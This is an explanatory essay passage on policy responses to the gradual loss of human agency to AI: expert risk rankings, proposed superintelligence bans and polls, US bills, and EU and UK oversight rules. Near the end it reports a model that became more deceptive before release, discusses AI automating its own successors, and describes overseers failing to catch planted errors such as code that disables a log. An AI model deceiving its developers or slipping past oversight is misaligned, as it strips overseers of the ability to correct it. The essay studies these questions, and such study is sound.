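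One of Jedlička's historical examples also lends some support to Kulveit and colleagues. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology only opens a door, and that people decide whether to go through it, and he applies this to weapons. But since the nineteenth century, governments have developed weapons partly because they feared that a rival would do so first, which is much the same pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Conflict over AI might produce firm rules while citizens still have leverage, or it might frighten a government into automating its police sooner. Jedlička aims to widen the range of possible futures, and he succeeds in making a smooth loss of control look less likely, but he doesn't make a good outcome look much more likely.

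### How fast organisations change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming this will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how people and organisations change than on how capable the technology is.

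An insurer that bought an AI better than its staff at settling claims would still have to rewrite its contracts, satisfy the regulator, persuade its managers, and work out who pays when the AI wrongly refuses a claim. That can take years, however capable the AI is. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers people can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Much of governing is open-ended, so if they are right, states may need human officials for longer than one would expect from AI's record in mathematics.

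If they are right, people have more time, during which governments and employers still depend on them. This doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario needs no sudden jump in ability and could unfold over decades. Slow change is also easier to miss. And existing organisations don't all have to change, because a new insurer with 20 employees and no old habits can take customers from one that is slow to adapt. The two views probably differ mainly on how strong that competition is. It will vary, since a start-up can replace an insurer much more easily than it can replace a court.

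They disagree less about what to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Kulveit and colleagues want stronger democratic processes, and measurements that would show whether people are losing influence, such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Those measurements would also help settle the disagreement about pace.

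### How 272 experts rank the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

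One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the top five for severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. It also missed the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from lost agency between 5 and 10 percent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, while five other risks stayed above 10 percent.

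These numbers are high for a risk outside the top group, and they probably shouldn't be taken literally. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

The ranking may also understate this risk. The scale measured harm in ten areas, including deaths, money, privacy and democratic norms, but agency was not one of them. A country whose people lived well and voted regularly but decided nothing would show little harm in most of these areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster on such a scale than a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' concerns, which suggests that some of them were worried about something the scale didn't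 measure. Five years is also a short time for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern for that reason, expecting people to neglect it during the only years in which they could still prevent the worst outcomes.

The experts were more worried about power ending up with a few people or organisations. They gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions, and 23.5 percent of them named it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues mention the argument about AI replacing human labour and consent when discussing why this risk would be so hard to reduce. A state that no longer needs its citizens endangers them whether a small group controls it or nobody does. The experts evidently found control by a small group easier to imagine by 2030.

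## Proposals to ban, limit or supervise superhuman AI

Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed banning superintelligence, slowing AI progress, requiring people to supervise AI systems, and redirecting development towards tools that leave decisions with their users. Each approach protects a different part of human agency. A ban would let people decide whether to build superintelligence at all, and slower progress would give them time to change course. Supervision lets someone overrule a particular system, and tools of this kind help users form their own judgments.

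### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out on 22 October 2025, although the institute's press page now shows a March 2026 date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

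*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

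Russell's description fits the condition about safety, but the condition about public buy-in would also let people refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, perhaps because they want their grandchildren to still have decisions to make. OpenAI has mostly offered public debate about how to live with superintelligence, whereas this condition would give the public a say in whether anyone builds it.

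The statement doesn't explain how to tell when either condition is met. It doesn't say which scientists must agree, or whether American approval would be enough for a machine that also affected Nigerians. Scientists would also find it hard to agree that a superintelligence was controllable before anyone had built something close to one. They could learn a good deal from weaker systems, but they disagree about how far those lessons would apply to superintelligence.

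### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned the polls it cites in support of a ban. In its autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or at all (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said people should never develop it, and 34 percent said they should do so only once it is confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. Nearly half of the 64 percent therefore wanted a stricter ban than the statement's, which could be lifted.

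Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95 percent includes people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under some regulation.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online in February 2026 (*New Poll*, 2026). Sixty-nine percent agreed with banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports it. Nine percent disagreed. The question mentioned safety and public support but none of the drawbacks of a ban, such as delayed cures or a rival country building superintelligence first. Support would probably have been lower if the question had included them.

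Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites figures showing that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But wanting AI to slow down is very different from wanting a particular ban, and most people have never had to weigh a ban against its drawbacks.

### Bills in the US Congress

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty modelled on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill has been in committee since September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could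 ban powerful AI in the US*, and Sanders plans to revive it in January.

Other lawmakers would let development continue but give the government power to control its speed or the release of new models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of these bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Two Democrats and a Republican drafted that act. The American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, is a narrower bill about weapons and cyberattacks.

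| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
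| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Require changes after a review of 30 to 60 days |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses AI systems designing their successors. Under the Act, the government could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development, and keep a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a rule about public release would miss.

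Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed another way to limit the speed of AI development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one. If a company needs 180 days to produce each new model, a 90-day wait would increase this to 270 days and cut its speed by a third. If AI later reduced the work to 30 days, the same wait would increase the total to 120 days and cut the speed by three-quarters. The rule would therefore slow development most if an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described began.

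But a waiting period limits only how often a company can improve its AI, not the size of each improvement. Four very large improvements a year could still be more than anyone could follow. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast".

The SAFE AI Act could also limit the size of each step, if regulators had a measure of capability that still worked. Anthropic's own tests had stopped registering improvement by August. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a recommendation by California officials to cap the computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research, which would be easier to measure. Inspectors can count chips, though they would also have to work out what the chips were doing. The cap would need to cover all of a company's models, because OpenAI's staff moved most of their work to other models when the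 company restricted one of them.

An agency needs enough competent staff to use any of these powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a different proposal for checks before release. It thought the checks would bind companies only in proportion to the capacity of the agency running them. According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, the American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is too little to hire many people who could otherwise work at OpenAI.

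Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when an understaffed agency misses its deadline for reviewing a model. The American AI Security Act would let the company release the model anyway, which gives the company less reason to help the reviewers finish on time. If the law instead strictly required approval before release, a staff shortage could keep a harmless and useful model from people for months.

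Timing is a more basic problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of its rules would not start until July 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, four months earlier.

Congress is unlikely to act that quickly. Trump could veto any of these bills, and Wiblin calculates that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects more from California's legislature, partly because the president cannot veto its bills.

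### Human oversight in Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for loans. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the systems. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026 but has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

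Article 14 protects a person's ability to judge and reverse individual decisions. A rejected applicant benefits if a recruiter can see that the system misread a career break as a dismissal. But the experiments with doctors suggest that knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it, and a recruiter with 300 applications to process in a morning has little time to challenge the system's decisions.

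For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border control. This is a better safeguard than awareness because people must actually check the match, although knowing what the system concluded may still influence them both.

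On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The compact's four principles are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

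Disclosure and independent checks would give people outside the companies some of the knowledge they need to object. But countries could sign an agreement and then interpret "human oversight" as they liked, for example by counting a clerk who approves a thousand decisions a day.

President Trump opposes international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That would leave oversight of AI to one person's judgment. Americans could replace him only at an election, and people in other countries could not replace him.

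In practice, Trump has relied on a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main measures as internal and external safety audits, and Hashim and colleagues report a White House deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors. An accord can take effect much sooner than a law. But Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, pointed out in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that a company that puts safety first can fall behind one that doesn't. A voluntary accord is therefore least reliable when keeping to it would mean a company losing its lead.

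### Designing AI that leaves judgment to its users

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is meant to redirect AI development as well as restrict it. Its supporters want AI that serves people without replacing them. They range from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union movement, to the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The declaration's principles include a way to shut down any powerful system promptly, a ban on AI that improves itself autonomously, legal liability for harm, and protection of children from emotional dependence on chatbots. They also include a conditional ban on superintelligence like the one in the 2025 statement.

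In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 80 percent of voters preferred the declaration's general approach, which combined human control with strong privacy rights, protection for children and accountable companies. Ten percent preferred the alternative, which was fast progress without heavy rules, leaving markets to decide what works. Voters who cared only about privacy could not choose it separately from the rest of the approach.

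Another pair of statements was about relationships. One was that AI should not replace family, friends, faith or community, and that children deserve extra protection. The other was that people should be able to use AI as a tutor, coach or companion if they want to. A person could easily agree with both. They conflict only if the government restricts companion chatbots for adults, which would protect some people's agency by taking a choice away from others. The case for such a restriction is much stronger for a lonely 12-year-old than for a widower who knows he is talking to a machine.

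Developers could also protect users' judgment without forbidding anything, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two others that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. As a group, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoyed effortful thinking.

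Professionals may not become more accurate by answering before they see an AI's advice, either. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, but took no longer over the task.

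Committing to an answer first therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That helps when their own judgment adds something, as it did for the British mammogram readers, and hurts when they defend a mistake. This approach would probably work best in schools, where students need the practice more than the right answer. A company that sells a general assistant has little reason to adopt a design its customers dislike, so schools and employers may have to ask for it. Users could also have the option to turn it on for subjects in which they want to stay competent.

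### Whether a law can define superintelligence

A ban needs a definition that a court can apply. The Future of Life Institute's statement describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while its press page uses "most" instead of "essentially all". Sanders and Casar's much broader ban covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", and any that someone could easily modify to do so. Sanders and Casar don't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert.

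Read literally, that definition may already cover AI models on sale today, which would then be subject to a permanent ban as well as the temporary pause. But if a narrower definition covered only systems that beat everyone at essentially everything, a company could argue that its model is legal because it does one task poorly, such as writing sonnets. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable.

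Laws cope with vague boundaries elsewhere. Nobody knows exactly how much alcohol makes a particular driver dangerous, but a limit on blood alcohol still works well enough. A regulator could likewise set limits on computing power or on specific abilities, such as designing a successor without help, and revise them as the technology changed. Some safe systems would exceed these limits, and a more efficient system might be dangerous while staying under a computing limit. The difficulty of defining the boundary is a weak reason to have no limits, though it is a good reason to let the regulator adjust them.

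### Rivals and delayed benefits

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Sanders and Casar accept that a national ban isn't enough, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Such agreements need inspections that each side trusts. Large data centres are hard to hide, but better methods may eventually let a country build the same system with far fewer chips.

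The argument about rivals also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If nobody can control it, an authoritarian government that wins the race loses power too. Rival governments then share a reason to stop, but only if they believe that superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that is unsure may keep going, especially if it suspects that its rivals are still building. Amodei's position is at least consistent, because he thinks safe development is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

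Delaying the benefits of superintelligence could do great harm. Suppose a safe superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, mainly by curing diseases. A five-year delay would then mean 50 million more deaths. But if the delay made a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people one percentage point less likely, it would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

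Nobody knows whether a delay would do that. A five-year delay might reduce the risk by much more if safety research succeeded, or increase it if a secretive rival caught up. The calculation also leaves out future generations and any loss of freedom that caused no deaths. A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily delay every benefit. Several signatories of the statement want narrower AI for medicine and science, which is similar to Microsoft's approach with its bounded systems. A tool built to find new antibiotics could save many of those lives without being better than people at everything else, though a general system might well find some cures sooner.

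### Overseeing a system nobody understands

Supervision and approval before release both depend on the people in charge being able to recognise danger. If they can't follow what a system is doing, they control it only in name. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that "as the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them". The AI Security Institute gave a similar warning in its letter to Burnham.

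Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project want to halt dangerous development altogether. They argue that scientists don't know how to reliably predict what a model might do, so approving models one at a time could give companies official permission to carry on as before, Common Dreams reported. This is a serious objection to the MONITOR Act and to much of the SAFE AI Act. It is weaker against limits on computing power, because a regulator can enforce those without understanding the model.

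People overseeing a system can catch some problems without fully understanding it. OpenAI's staff cancelled the release of one of their models after noticing that it had become more deceptive. A licensing authority with access to the same tests could have refused to approve it. Auditors can also check the results of a system's decisions, as researchers did when they found that a hospital model missed most cases of sepsis. But a law that requires "meaningful human oversight" needs a way to tell when oversight is no longer meaningful.

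A regulator could test the staff who oversee an AI system by secretly planting errors in its output, such as a loan refused because of a misread salary or a line of code that disables a log, and counting how many they catch. If they caught 9 out of 10 last year and 3 out of 10 this year, the company would have to slow down or give the system narrower tasks. Staff might also become more alert because they expected planted errors. The test would be least informative about the most capable systems, because the regulator can plant only errors that a person or another AI already knows how to recognise.
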